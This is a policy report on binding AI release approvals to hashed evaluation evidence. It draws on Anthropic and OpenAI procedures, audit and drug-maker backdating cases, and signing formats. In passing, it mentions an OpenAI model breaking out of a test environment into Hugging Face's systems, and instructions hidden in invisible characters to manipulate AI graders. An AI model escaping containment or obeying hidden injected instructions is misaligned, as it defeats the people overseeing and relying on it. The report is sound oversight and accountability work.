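# Binding AI Safety Approvals to the Evaluation Evidence They Cite

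## What an evidence-bound approval is and how AI developers approve releases now

An evidence-bound approval is a signed decision to deploy an AI model that contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the finished evaluation results behind the decision. The hash can only be computed from those results, so nobody can complete the approval before they exist. This addresses a narrow problem in AI governance, which is that a published test result does not show when the company made its release decision. Companies that build the most capable models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and senior staff then decide whether to release them. Outsiders mostly learn about both steps from documents the company publishes afterwards.

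In a hypothetical release of Model M, the developer's testers ran 12 evaluations, which produced 16,384 files of evidence (prompts, transcripts and scores) and a 1,100-page report. They closed the evidence at 14:00, an executive signed the approval at 14:11, and the model went live at 18:00 the same day. By these times, the approval came eleven minutes after the evidence closed. But the developer recorded all the times itself, and the executive could have signed before 14:00 and entered 14:11 afterwards. Even if the times are right, eleven minutes is too short to read the report, which would take a pace of 100 pages a minute.

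In this report, the signer is the person whose signature the developer's rules require before deployment. The evaluator is the person or team, inside or outside the company, that runs the tests and finalizes the evidence. The evidence bundle is the complete set of files the approval relies on.

### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and logs

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing any bit of the file gives a different one. If someone edits a single score in Model M's results from 71 to 17, the file's hash no longer matches the original. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, lists a 64-character string beside each saved copy, in the format of the widely used SHA-256 hash. The string for the July copy of one OpenAI page begins 038297ec. The August copy differs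 by one sentence, and its string begins 50490ffa. Comparing the two strings doesn't reveal that the pages are nearly identical. A single string, called the root hash, can represent all 16,384 of Model M's files.

A digital signature is data that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given document, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If Model M's signer approves a release to 1,000 testers and somebody later edits the text to read "all users", the check fails. A valid signature shows that the document was signed with a particular key, but not that the key's owner read the document or was the one who signed it.

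A timestamp is evidence that a document existed by a certain time. It is credible when it comes from someone with no stake in what time it shows, whereas a time that the signer types into the approval is only a claim. For example, an outside service might receive the hash of Model M's approval at 14:12 and return a signed note of the hash and the time.

A tamper-evident log is a record that people can add to but cannot alter or delete from without detection. In a simple version, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so deleting Model M's 14:11 approval would break the chain at the next entry. A developer could still rebuild the rest of the chain from that point, so someone outside the company needs to keep a copy of a recent hash.

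### Four faults in an approval

Including a hash of the evidence in an approval deals well with pre-signing and swapped evidence. It helps with backdating only when combined with an outside timestamp or log, and it does nothing to stop people from approving evidence they haven't read.

Pre-signing means signing an approval before the evidence is finished. Suppose Model M's executive signs at 09:00, while four of the 12 evaluations are still running, because the early results look fine and the launch is already scheduled. If the signature must include the root hash of the finished bundle, this one is invalid, because the hash will not exist until 14:00. How strongly the hash proves that signing came after the evaluations depends on whether anyone could have guessed the evidence in advance.

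Evidence can also be swapped after approval. Suppose the executive signs at 14:11 on the true results, and at 16:00 someone replaces an embarrassing transcript with a better one from a repeat run. Anyone who has the approval and the files can recompute the hash and see that it no longer matches the one in the approval. The developer could still hide the swap by discarding the original approval and signing a new one over the new files, so the approval also needs protection, which a tamper-evident log can provide.

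Backdating a record means giving it a date earlier than when it was made. Suppose Model M goes live at 18:00 with no approval. The next morning a manager notices, writes one and dates it 14:11 the day before. The evidence has existed since 14:00, so the manager can include the correct hash in the late approval. The hash shows that the approval was signed after the evidence existed, but not how long after. Showing that it was signed before release requires something outside the approval, such as a timestamp proving that the approval existed before the model went live.

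The cryptography cannot show whether a signer read the report. A signer who studied it for a week and one who never opened it would put the same 64 characters into the approval. A tidy, verifiable record may even make an unread approval look more careful than it was.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets out the approval procedure for its Claude models. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy's main document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. They approve the report and make the final decision on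 any deployment or development plans that follow from it. The officer's duties also include approving relevant deployment decisions based on the risk assessments.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear about the decision after the two executives have made it. They also receive the report and the internal feedback at that point. Their approval is required only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

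The timing of these reports complicates binding approvals to them. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each model, and a report may describe the situation up to 30 days before its publication. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must provide a separate analysis of that model. If it judges that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish such an analysis. So if Model M were Anthropic's, an approval containing the latest Risk Report's hash could tie the signer to evidence about older models, and the approval would need the hash of Model M's own results.

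These documents are long; the August 2026 report runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic also had one of its models check the draft for omissions and misstatements, with access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. The check took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Model M's human signer had less than half that time for a report about six times as long.

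Outsiders see a redacted version of the report. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to explain it briefly, and it shares the full text with at least 200 employees. It must get outside review when the trust asks for it, or when a heavily redacted report covers models that have crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Much of their criticism will therefore arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing outside review before the board and the trust do their own, and may later require this.

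A reviewer can see much more than the public. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February 2026 report, the evaluation nonprofit METR drew on five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material helps a reviewer judge whether the reasoning is sound. The policy also provides for a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. That review is more relevant to whether the executives signed before or after the evidence was complete, but the reviewer would have to work from whatever records the company kept. The policy does not require a hash, a digital signature or a timestamp on the evidence or the approval.

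In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) aims to have centralised records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. The published goal does not specify whether a release approval counts as a critical activity or whether the records will be tamper-evident. If the records included both evaluation results and approvals, an examiner could compare their times in one place, but the records would still be poor protection against backdating if Anthropic could edit them.

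### OpenAI

OpenAI involves more people in the decision. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group reviews one document on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. An evidence-bound version of this procedure would need at least the advisory group and leadership to sign the same root hash. Otherwise leadership could approve one set of results based on advice about another.

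OpenAI has committed to publishing its test findings with each frontier release, and it does so in system cards. A system card can report these findings without showing whether leadership made the release decision before or after the last test ended.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework still appears to be in force. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside it for legal compliance; OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after one of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the Preparedness Framework but gave no new text. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds,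 rating the Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the framework's highest level. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

It is less clear who now prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

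OpenAI's most recent account of the whole path to release is *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. "May" leaves it unclear whether the group has looked at a given release. Requiring the group's signature on every approval would remove that doubt.

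For training runs, OpenAI has published stricter guidelines than these. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The details here come from 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Under the guidelines, a colleague must write a dissent looking for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and each can veto the run. Auditors must get enough access to verify the argument. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof storage for transcripts of its agents in training, evaluation and internal use. It was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

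That storage rule is the closest either company's published procedures come to evidence binding. It would prevent anyone from rewriting the evaluation transcripts to suit a decision, but it would not link the decision to the transcripts. A leader could still sign before the tests had finished, and nobody could tell from the preserved files unless the approval included a reliable timestamp or a hash of the transcripts.

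### Whether anyone requires a hash

No AI developer or law appears to require a release approval to contain a hash of its evidence. This finding is tentative because developers keep much of their internal procedure private, and one may already require this. The laws are unlikely to require much more than companies already do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' own safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

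Developers could bind approvals to evidence with technology they already use or have prototyped. In October 2024, Anthropic planned security measures that included requiring software packages to carry records of their origin and blocking unapproved programs on staff computers (Anthropic, 2026). Two years later, in an update to its roadmap, it reported that it now signs all its internal traffic in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It has also built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of model weights. Applied to evaluation transcripts, the same kind of check could show that the answers in Model M's bundle came from Model M and not from an earlier, tamer version. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to place outside evaluators inside their operations, so people on site could hold a copy of a hash. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded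 assessments* describes this arrangement for four organisations.

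## Cases in which approval came before the evidence

Most documented cases of early or misdated approval come from auditing and drug manufacturing. In both industries, someone must sign off on evidence before a report or product goes out, and regulators can inspect the files afterwards. Outsiders know much less about how AI companies make these decisions. The best-known AI case, OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024, became public because employees spoke anonymously to a newspaper.

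In an audit, an accounting firm checks a company's accounts and issues a report that investors rely on. The evidence is a file of working papers, each of which records a piece of the work, such as a check that customers owe what the company's books show. The person who did the work and a reviewer both sign the paper. The working papers correspond to Model M's evidence bundle, and the audit report to its release approval.

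### Blank papers at KPMG's Indian firms

During a 2017 audit of a public company, staff at KPMG India, including the partner in charge, Sagar Pravin Lakhani, signed dozens of working papers that were still blank. The team later replaced the blanks with completed papers, in many cases after the firm had issued its audit report, but the original sign-off dates remained. According to the International Accounting Bulletin, the firm knew that its software allowed people to change a paper without changing the sign-off date.

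In December 2022 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, fined the firm $1 million and ordered it to review its quality controls. It also fined Lakhani $75,000 and suspended him from working for registered audit firms for a year. Neither the firm nor Lakhani admitted or denied the findings (Ho, 2022, *U.S. Audit Regulator Sanctions Three Foreign KPMG Affiliates*).

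A year later, India's own regulator found the same weakness at BSR & Co., another firm in the KPMG network. The National Financial Reporting Authority's *Inspection Report 2022* (2023) covers five audits of accounts for the year to March 2021. One working paper described a meeting held on 13 May 2021, but its sign-off was dated 12 May. Another was a letter dated 18 May, which the preparer and reviewer had apparently signed off on 16 and 17 May. In a third case, someone created two spreadsheets eight days after the audit report came out and modified them five days later. The file didn't show who had made the changes or why.

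The inspectors could spot the first two cases because the papers contained their own dates. A page of calculations or a table of Model M's test scores might have given them no clue.

BSR told the regulator that it was moving to a new version of the software, shortening the deadline for assembling files, and training its staff. The regulator replied that these steps did not address the problem. The inspection report did not include a fine.

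A signed hash would have shown that Lakhani had not signed the completed paper, because the hash of a blank file would not have matched it. He could still have signed the blank file, though. To prevent early signing, KPMG would have needed someone else to close the file first, and software that refused signatures until then.

BSR also had an audit file that contained only drafts of the client's financial statements and the audit report, and these differed from the versions on the Bombay Stock Exchange's website. The firm called this an inadvertent error. If the sign-off had included hashes of the final documents, a reader could have seen at once that the drafts didn't match.

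Hashes are less useful when the people changing the evidence can also change the hashes. The PCAOB found that KPMG's Colombian firm had altered the files of two audits in 2016, before an inspection. Staff used administrative passwords to backdate the changes. The PCAOB fined the firm $4 million for this and for cheating on internal training exams, and barred three people from the profession, who could apply to return after one to three years. Someone with that access could perhaps also have replaced a hash stored with the files, but not a copy kept outside the firm.

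### Changed clocks at Deloitte Canada

Deloitte Canada tried to prevent false dates by changing its software, and some of its auditors soon found a way around the change.

Canadian auditing standards require auditors to record who did each piece of work and when they completed it, as well as who reviewed it and when. Until an update on 7 November 2016, Deloitte's software let auditors choose the date of a sign-off. The firm's guide told them to enter the actual date of signing, and to add a note if they had finished the work on a different day. After the update, the software took the date from the clock on the auditor's own computer.

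Staff at Deloitte's National Office, which was responsible for introducing the change, had realised that auditors could reset their clocks. According to CPA Ontario's *Settlement Agreement*, an account of the case that Deloitte and Ontario's accounting regulator agreed on, the staff looked for a way to prevent or detect this and concluded that there was none. They considered telling auditors not to do it, but decided that a warning might spread the idea. Meanwhile, the sentence telling auditors to use the actual date disappeared from the guide.

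Auditors began changing their computer clocks shortly after the update. CPA Ontario's investigators identified at least 35 members, some of them partners, who had backdated sign-offs or told others to do so, on more than 930 working papers in 39 audits. More than half of the identified backdating happened after the firm had issued the audit report and made the sign-off appear to predate it.

A tool meant to keep the files in order was part of the cause. CPAB's *Order* (2021), from Canada's national audit regulator, explains that teams ran a Deloitte program to find missing sign-offs and inconsistencies, such as a preparer's signature dated later than the reviewer's. A team member would then ask colleagues, including partners, to add the missing signatures with earlier dates. The records looked better but were no more accurate. A release check that only looks for a full set of plausible dates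 could cause the same problem at an AI company.

Two partners learned of the backdating in early 2017 and told their own teams to stop, but didn't raise it with the firm's leaders. Another partner raised it with them in February 2018. In early March the firm blocked staff from changing the dates on their computers, though at least one partner continued backdating until May.

The PCAOB fined Deloitte $350,000 in September 2021 over six audits and two quarterly reviews under US standards, according to Going Concern's *Deloitte Canada Fined $350,000 By the PCAOB For Fudging Audit Workpapers*. CPAB found backdating in work for 29 clients. It publicly censured the firm, charged it C$100,000 for costs and ordered extra training. Deloitte neither admitted nor denied either regulator's findings, but it admitted breaches in its later settlement with CPA Ontario. Investment Executive's *CPA Ontario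 sanctions Deloitte over backdating* reported that the settlement included a C$900,000 fine and C$695,000 in costs.

The auditors said they had been trying to show when they did the work and to avoid having to add a note. Deloitte accepted this, concluding that they had "tried to do the right thing but in the wrong way". CPA Ontario was less convinced, because its investigators found that many of the chosen dates did not match when the auditors had completed the work.

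By then it was too late to establish exactly what had happened. Deloitte's investigation took more than a year and included about 100 interviews and a review of some 83,000 emails. Computer logs went back six months at most, and they showed how long a clock had been wrong but not what the auditor had done in that time. Investigators found most of the cases through emails, so they could easily have missed anyone who backdated without writing about it.

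A hash inside each sign-off would not have prevented this, because the papers already existed when the auditors signed. An outside timestamp would have shown the actual time of signing, regardless of the time set on the auditor's computer.

If the audit report had contained a root hash covering every working paper and its signatures, it could have exposed the sign-offs that auditors added after the report came out. Adding a signature later would have changed the file's hash, which would no longer have matched the one in the report. Some mismatches would have been innocent, since teams were still assembling their final files at that stage, so an inspector would also have needed to see which papers had changed.

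### Releases ahead of the tests

Sometimes the dates are accurate but the work is incomplete. In August 2023 the PCAOB (2023) sanctioned the Indian audit firm K G Somani & Co. and its partner Anuj Somani over a 2020 audit. Somani had not performed all the necessary procedures before the firm released its report. The PCAOB imposed fines totalling $175,000, suspended Somani and required the firm to hire an independent consultant.

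A hash would probably have made no difference here, since the firm could have calculated one from whatever was in the file. The same would be true if Model M's developer ran nine of the 12 evaluations and closed the bundle. To catch the missing three, the approval would need a list of the required tests, and someone would have to compare the list with the results.

Drug makers must also test their products before release. They make medicines in batches, and a quality unit is supposed to check each batch's records before the batch leaves the factory. The tests include an assay, which measures how much active ingredient the product contains.

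In an August 2019 warning letter, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2019) objected that the South Korean company Enprani used batch records pre-printed with the word "approved", which marked assay results as acceptable before anyone had recorded them. The quality unit also decided on releases without reviewing the entire record. Staff admitted that the factory had stopped testing for the active ingredient, according to FDAnews' *FDA Warns South Korean Drugmaker for Multiple cGMP Failures*. Enprani told the FDA that it had hired a consultant, but the agency found this response inadequate.

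This is the clearest case of approval before evidence, and the one where a hash would have helped most directly. If each approval had needed a hash of the assay results, Enprani would have had to either wait for the results or invent them, and an approval containing a hash of invented results would still pass the check.

The case of PT. MegaSurya Mas, an Indonesian company, is less clear. FDA's *PT. MegaSurya Mas* (2020), a warning letter, followed a factory inspection that began on 11 November 2019. According to Redica Systems, which collects regulatory data, MegaSurya Mas admitted that a batch release document dated 14 August 2019 included at least one test from November. Oakes (2020), in *FDA warns firm*, reported that the FDA found the company had carried out some release tests after the batches had gone out. In June 2020 the agency put the company on an import alert, which allows US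 officials to detain its products at the border without examining them. The warning letter came two months later.

Someone may have signed the document in August and added the test result in November. A hash in the August signature would have exposed that addition. Or someone may have written the whole document in November and dated it August, which only a timestamp or some other outside record would have shown.

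Requiring an outside laboratory's signature can make early approval harder. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA also warned Health Pharma USA in December 2019 after finding that it had released aspirin and acetaminophen tablets before a contract laboratory had approved the release tests. If the release document had needed a hash of the final results signed by the laboratory, Health Pharma couldn't have produced that signature itself. It would have had to wait or release the tablets without a valid document. If Model M's evaluator were an outside company, its signature could work the same way.

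### The GPT-4o launch

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet that date, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. The company invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One person complained to the Post that OpenAI had planned the party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI has since revised its safety framework.

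OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4 Omni took a single week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one of a newspaper's three anonymous sources as saying that the company had "basically failed at the process". But a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, said the week had been enough to complete them, according to Barrett Media's *OpenAI Employees Believe Company Rushed Safety Protocol on GPT4-Omni* (2024). Windows Central reported that OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged the launch had been stressful. None of these reports mentions a penalty.

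The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could have finished every test before the launch and still have decided to release before testing began. The party invitation wasn't a formal approval, and the reports don't establish when anyone approved the release.

OpenAI's published documents don't settle the matter either. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the safety evaluations, is dated 8 August, about three months after the launch. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed deployment only if a model's risk rating after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The card could show that GPT-4o met this standard, but because it was published in August, it is weak evidence of what information the leaders had in May.

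OpenAI could have partly filled that gap by publishing the root hash of its test results on launch day and giving the files to an outside examiner later. If the files matched the hash, the examiner would know that those exact results had existed by launch day. This would be useful evidence against a charge that the company had finished the tests after releasing the model.

Requiring the approval to include a hash of the test results wouldn't have addressed the employees' main complaint, which was that the tests seemed like an afterthought. If OpenAI's leaders were going to launch whatever the tests found, they could have waited for the results, included the hash in the approval and signed it.

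A large launch needs computing capacity and staff arranged beforehand, so it is reasonable to set a date in advance if a bad result could still change the plan. Suppose Model M's developer had booked the 18:00 launch a month earlier. The signature at 14:11 was a real decision if the executive would have cancelled the launch over a failed bioweapons evaluation, and a formality if nothing could have stopped it. The approval would contain the same hash in either case, so an examiner could learn more from how often the developer had delayed or cancelled a release because of its tests. It would help if the developer kept signed records of its refusals as well as its approvals.

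### What a required hash would have changed

The table assumes that every approval had to contain a hash of the evidence it relied on, and that someone later compared that hash with the evidence. It does not assume an outside timestamp. For the audit firms, "approval" covers both the sign-offs on working papers and the final report.

| Case | Fault | Effect of a required hash |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG India, 2017 | Staff signed blank papers and filled them in later | Exposes the change; prevents the early signature only if someone else must close the file first |
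| BSR & Co., 2021 | Staff changed or added papers after sign-off | Exposes the changes |
| KPMG Colombia, 2016 | Staff altered files before an inspection and backdated the changes | Exposes the changes if a copy of the hash is out of the firm's reach |
| Deloitte Canada, 2016–2018 | Auditors signed late and reset their clocks to show earlier dates | No difference to the false dates; a hash in the audit report exposes signatures added after it |
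| K G Somani, 2020 | The firm issued its report before completing the necessary work | No difference without a list of the work due |
| Enprani, 2019 | Forms came with "approved" already printed on them | Prevents approval before results, but not invented results |
| MegaSurya Mas, 2019 | A release document dated August included a test from November | Exposes a result added later; no difference if the whole document was backdated |
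| Health Pharma USA, 2019 | The company released tablets before the laboratory approved the tests | Prevents a valid approval if the hash needs the laboratory's signature |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2024 | Leaders set the launch date, and the company planned a party, before testing began | No difference if the tests finished before the launch, as OpenAI's account implies |

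## Freezing the evidence and writing the approval

Auditors at KPMG India could sign blank papers because nobody had to close the file first. An evidence-bound approval starts with closing the file. The evaluator gathers the evidence, fixes its form and reduces it to a single hash. The signer then writes an approval containing that hash. For Model M, the evaluator hands over to the signer at 14:00.

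### What the bundle holds

The bundle has to identify the system that the evaluator tested by more than its product name, because developers often change the instructions, filters and software behind a name without changing the name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) that the name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still held.

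Ristea and Mavroudis also studied a more precise label, a code that OpenAI returns with some of its answers and that is meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, they repeatedly sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. Four of the names included a date, which researchers commonly take to mean a fixed version, but these still returned between 37 and 163 different codes. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, so many of the differences may come from hardware and have little effect on the answers.

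Hashes are more exact, but the evaluator must decide what to hash. Ristea and Mavroudis count anything that could materially affect the tested behaviour as part of the configuration, including the servers and the software that routes requests to them. If Model M's approval covered all of that, it would lapse whenever a request went to a different type of machine. It seems more workable to hash the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to it), the safeguard settings and the model's tools, and only list the permitted hardware and serving software. But a faulty software update could then disable a filter without changing any of the hashes.

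The evaluator records these hashes in a small configuration file, and the hash of that file identifies Model M as tested. The full bundle contains:

- the configuration file;
- the test plan, with the 12 required evaluations and the results that would block a release;
- the test code, including the instructions and scoring rubric for any AI model that graded the answers;
- full transcripts, with every prompt, response and use of a tool;
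- the scores, each with a reference to the transcripts behind it;
- failed and abandoned runs, with the reason each one stopped;
- known limitations, such as a test that covered only English;
- the evaluator's signed statement that the work is finished.

The test plan would expose gaps like those in K G Somani's audit. The evaluator should write it before testing begins. Otherwise, they could drop an evaluation that went badly and write a plan for the remaining 11. The bundle should include failed runs because a passing score means less if it came on the fifth attempt. However, a hash can't reveal a run that the evaluator left out.

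With a configuration file, readers also have only the evaluator's word that those weights produced those transcripts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes stronger evidence for a different use, where a funding agency scores grant applications with a language model. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The chip signs a hash of the loaded model, rubric and prompt template. Software inside the sealed area then hashes the input and output and signs the whole record before anything leaves.

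For Model M, this would tie each transcript to particular weights. It would require trusting the chip's manufacturer, and it would not show that the test was good. It would also slow the model down, and Bicakci advises agencies to measure by how much. It might therefore be better to use it only for the few evaluations that matter most to the release decision, rather than for all 12.

### Fixing the file formats

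The same results can produce different hashes if programs save them differently. One program may save a score as `{"score": 71}` and another as `{"score":71}`, without the space. Changing the order of fields, the line endings or the number format (71.0 instead of 71) also changes the hash. If an auditor exported Model M's scores from a database a year later with a newer version of the software, unaltered results could fail the check.

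The simplest remedy is never to regenerate the files. The evaluator saves each file once, makes it read-only and hashes its exact bytes. If people need to regenerate a file, the developer must define a canonical form, meaning a single permitted way to write any given content. This form fixes the order of the fields, the spacing, the character encoding, the number of decimal places and the time zone. The approval needs a canonical form too, because the signer and the checker must work from identical bytes.

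Bicakci has the agency hash each grant application twice, once as it arrives and again after software has reduced it to its visible text. This reduction removes invisible characters, in which an applicant could hide instructions to the AI grader. The software also reports anything suspicious it finds. Keeping both hashes lets an auditor check that the cleaning removed nothing important.

Evaluators of AI models should be wary of cleaning their transcripts like this, because invisible characters may be the attack they are testing. If one of Model M's evaluations hid a forbidden request in invisible characters, cleaning the transcript would delete what made the model misbehave. The canonical form should apply only to the structure around the text, such as field names and spacing, and leave the prompts and responses unchanged.

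### Building the tree of hashes

The evaluator next lists the files in a manifest, with one line per file giving its name, size and hash. Hashing the manifest would detect any later change, but an examiner would then need the whole manifest to check a single transcript. The hashes alone would take 524,288 bytes, and the file names could reveal what the developer tests for.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. Software hashes each of the 16,384 manifest lines to make the bottom row of the tree. It joins each hash to its neighbour and hashes the pair, which gives a second row of 8,192. The third row has 4,096, and so on. Because 16,384 is 2 to the power of 14, one hash remains after 14 rounds, and this is the root hash. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the rules are:

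```
bottom row:   H(0 ‖ manifest line)
other rows:   H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)
```

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a manifest line. Changing one character of a transcript changes that file's hash, its manifest line and every hash on the path up to the root.

Suppose there are only four files, A to D, and an examiner holds C. The examiner computes C's hash in the bottom row, combines it with D's hash to get the hash of the pair, and combines that with the hash of A and B to get the root. This requires only two other hashes, and the examiner doesn't see the other three files.

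For Model M, the examiner needs one neighbouring hash for each of the 14 rounds. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 14 × 32 = 448 bytes. Doubling the number of files would add one more hash. The examiner also needs the file's manifest line and its position, which determines whether each neighbour goes on the left or the right. If the calculation ends in the root hash from the approval, the file was in the bundle.

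The neighbouring hashes could still leak information about short, predictable files. If the file next to C contained only "pass" or "fail", the examiner could hash both versions and see which hash matched. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a random string to each manifest line and revealing it only to people allowed to see that file.

The last file added is the evaluator's statement that all 12 evaluations are finished. It is added along with the completion value, a secret random number that keeps anyone from calculating the root hash early. The statement cannot contain the root hash, because the root hash depends on the statement, so the evaluator signs the root hash separately and sends it to the signer.

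### Writing the approval

Model M's approval could fit on one page. The hashes in this sample are invented and shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | Model M, public launch, request 0412 |
| Model configuration | 7be1…90c4 |
| Evidence root hash | c49d…17fa |
| Report given to signer | 2f08…b6d3 (1,100 pages) |
| Scope | Chat app and programming interface, all adult users; no customer fine-tuning |
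| Conditions | Bioweapons filter on for every user; at most 50 actions per task without human confirmation |
| Reasons | No result reached a blocking level. The weakest was in cybersecurity, where the model completed 4 of 20 attacks with safeguards on |
| Dissents | One: the cybersecurity lead wanted two more days of testing (text at e15a…4c77) |
| Expiry | Launch within 24 hours; new approval within 90 days |
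| Signature | Name and role of signer; "approval"; 14:11 |

The request number ties the approval to one release. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) uses a similar method to control AI agents that take high-stakes actions, such as deploying new software. Each request gets a random identifier, and every piece of signed evidence for the request must include it. A central program rejects evidence that has a different identifier or has expired. For Model M, this would stop someone from reusing an approval for 1,000 testers to launch the model to everyone. The signature has to cover the identifier, the expiry time and all the other fields, or someone could extend the expiry time without invalidating the signature.

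Conditions are most useful when an outsider can check them. For example, the bioweapons filter's settings are part of the hashed configuration, so an examiner can compare them with the live system's settings. An examiner couldn't check a promise to "monitor misuse closely" in this way.

The signer should personally write the reasons for approval and cite specific results. This doesn't prove that the signer read the report, but a reason that contradicts the evidence would suggest that they didn't read it carefully. Dissents need a separate field because colleagues may write them after the evidence is frozen. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs already require a written dissent, and a release approval could include the hash of a similar document.

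US rules have governed drug makers' electronic signatures since 1997. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), known as Part 11, requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Section 11.70 requires companies to link each signature to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record by ordinary means. Where appropriate, companies' systems must also enforce the permitted order of steps, which Enprani bypassed on paper by using pre-printed approvals.

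The linking rule protects the signed document but not the evidence behind it. An approval that read "I have reviewed the evaluation report" could comply even if someone rewrote the report the next day. The European Union's requirements for advanced electronic signatures, reproduced in GMP-Verlag's *What are the requirements for advanced electronic signatures?*, have the same limit, because the rule that any later change must be detectable covers only the signed data.

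A European Medicines Agency guideline comes closer by requiring an unbreakable link between a signature on a separate page and the document it concerns, according to an excerpt in *Compliance with European Medicines Agency guideline*, a thread on Adobe's user forum. Model M's approval is in effect a separate signature page for 16,384 files, and the root hash provides the link. None of these rules were written for AI releases, but a developer could adopt them voluntarily.

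### Formats to borrow

Software companies already exchange signed statements about programs, known as attestations, and an approval could use the same format. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, an attestation contains a subject (the software it applies to), a predicate (the details), and the predicate's type. Model M's configuration file would be the subject, and the predicate would hold the root hash and the rest of the approval.

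The approval should list only SHA-256 hashes and have only one subject. An attestation may list several hashes of the same file, made with different algorithms, and in-toto accepts a match on any one of them. If one algorithm were weak, an attacker might need to defeat only that one. The Rust version of sigstore, a software library for checking signatures, reads only the first subject and warns if there are more. If the weights came first and the system prompt second, the library wouldn't check the prompt. It also doesn't inspect the predicate, so the developer would have to check the evidence hash separately.

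*Verification summary*, from the software supply chain security framework SLSA, is a ready-made predicate for a similar purpose. It records that somebody checked a piece of software against a policy, and whether the software passed. It has fields for the policy's hash, which could point to Model M's test plan, and for the hashes of the attestations the checker used. Because the result can be "failed", it could also record a refusal to release a model.

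SLSA makes the list of attestations optional, though a checker who fills it in must include everything used. An evidence-bound approval would have to require the list. A bigger difficulty is that SLSA has no fields for dissents or an expiry date. Developers may add fields, but programs that read the format must ignore any they don't recognise. A standard tool could therefore accept Model M's approval months after it had expired. A new predicate type would be safer, because a tool that didn't recognise it would have no basis for treating it as a pass. The in-toto project maintains a set of vetted types and takes suggestions for uses they don't cover.

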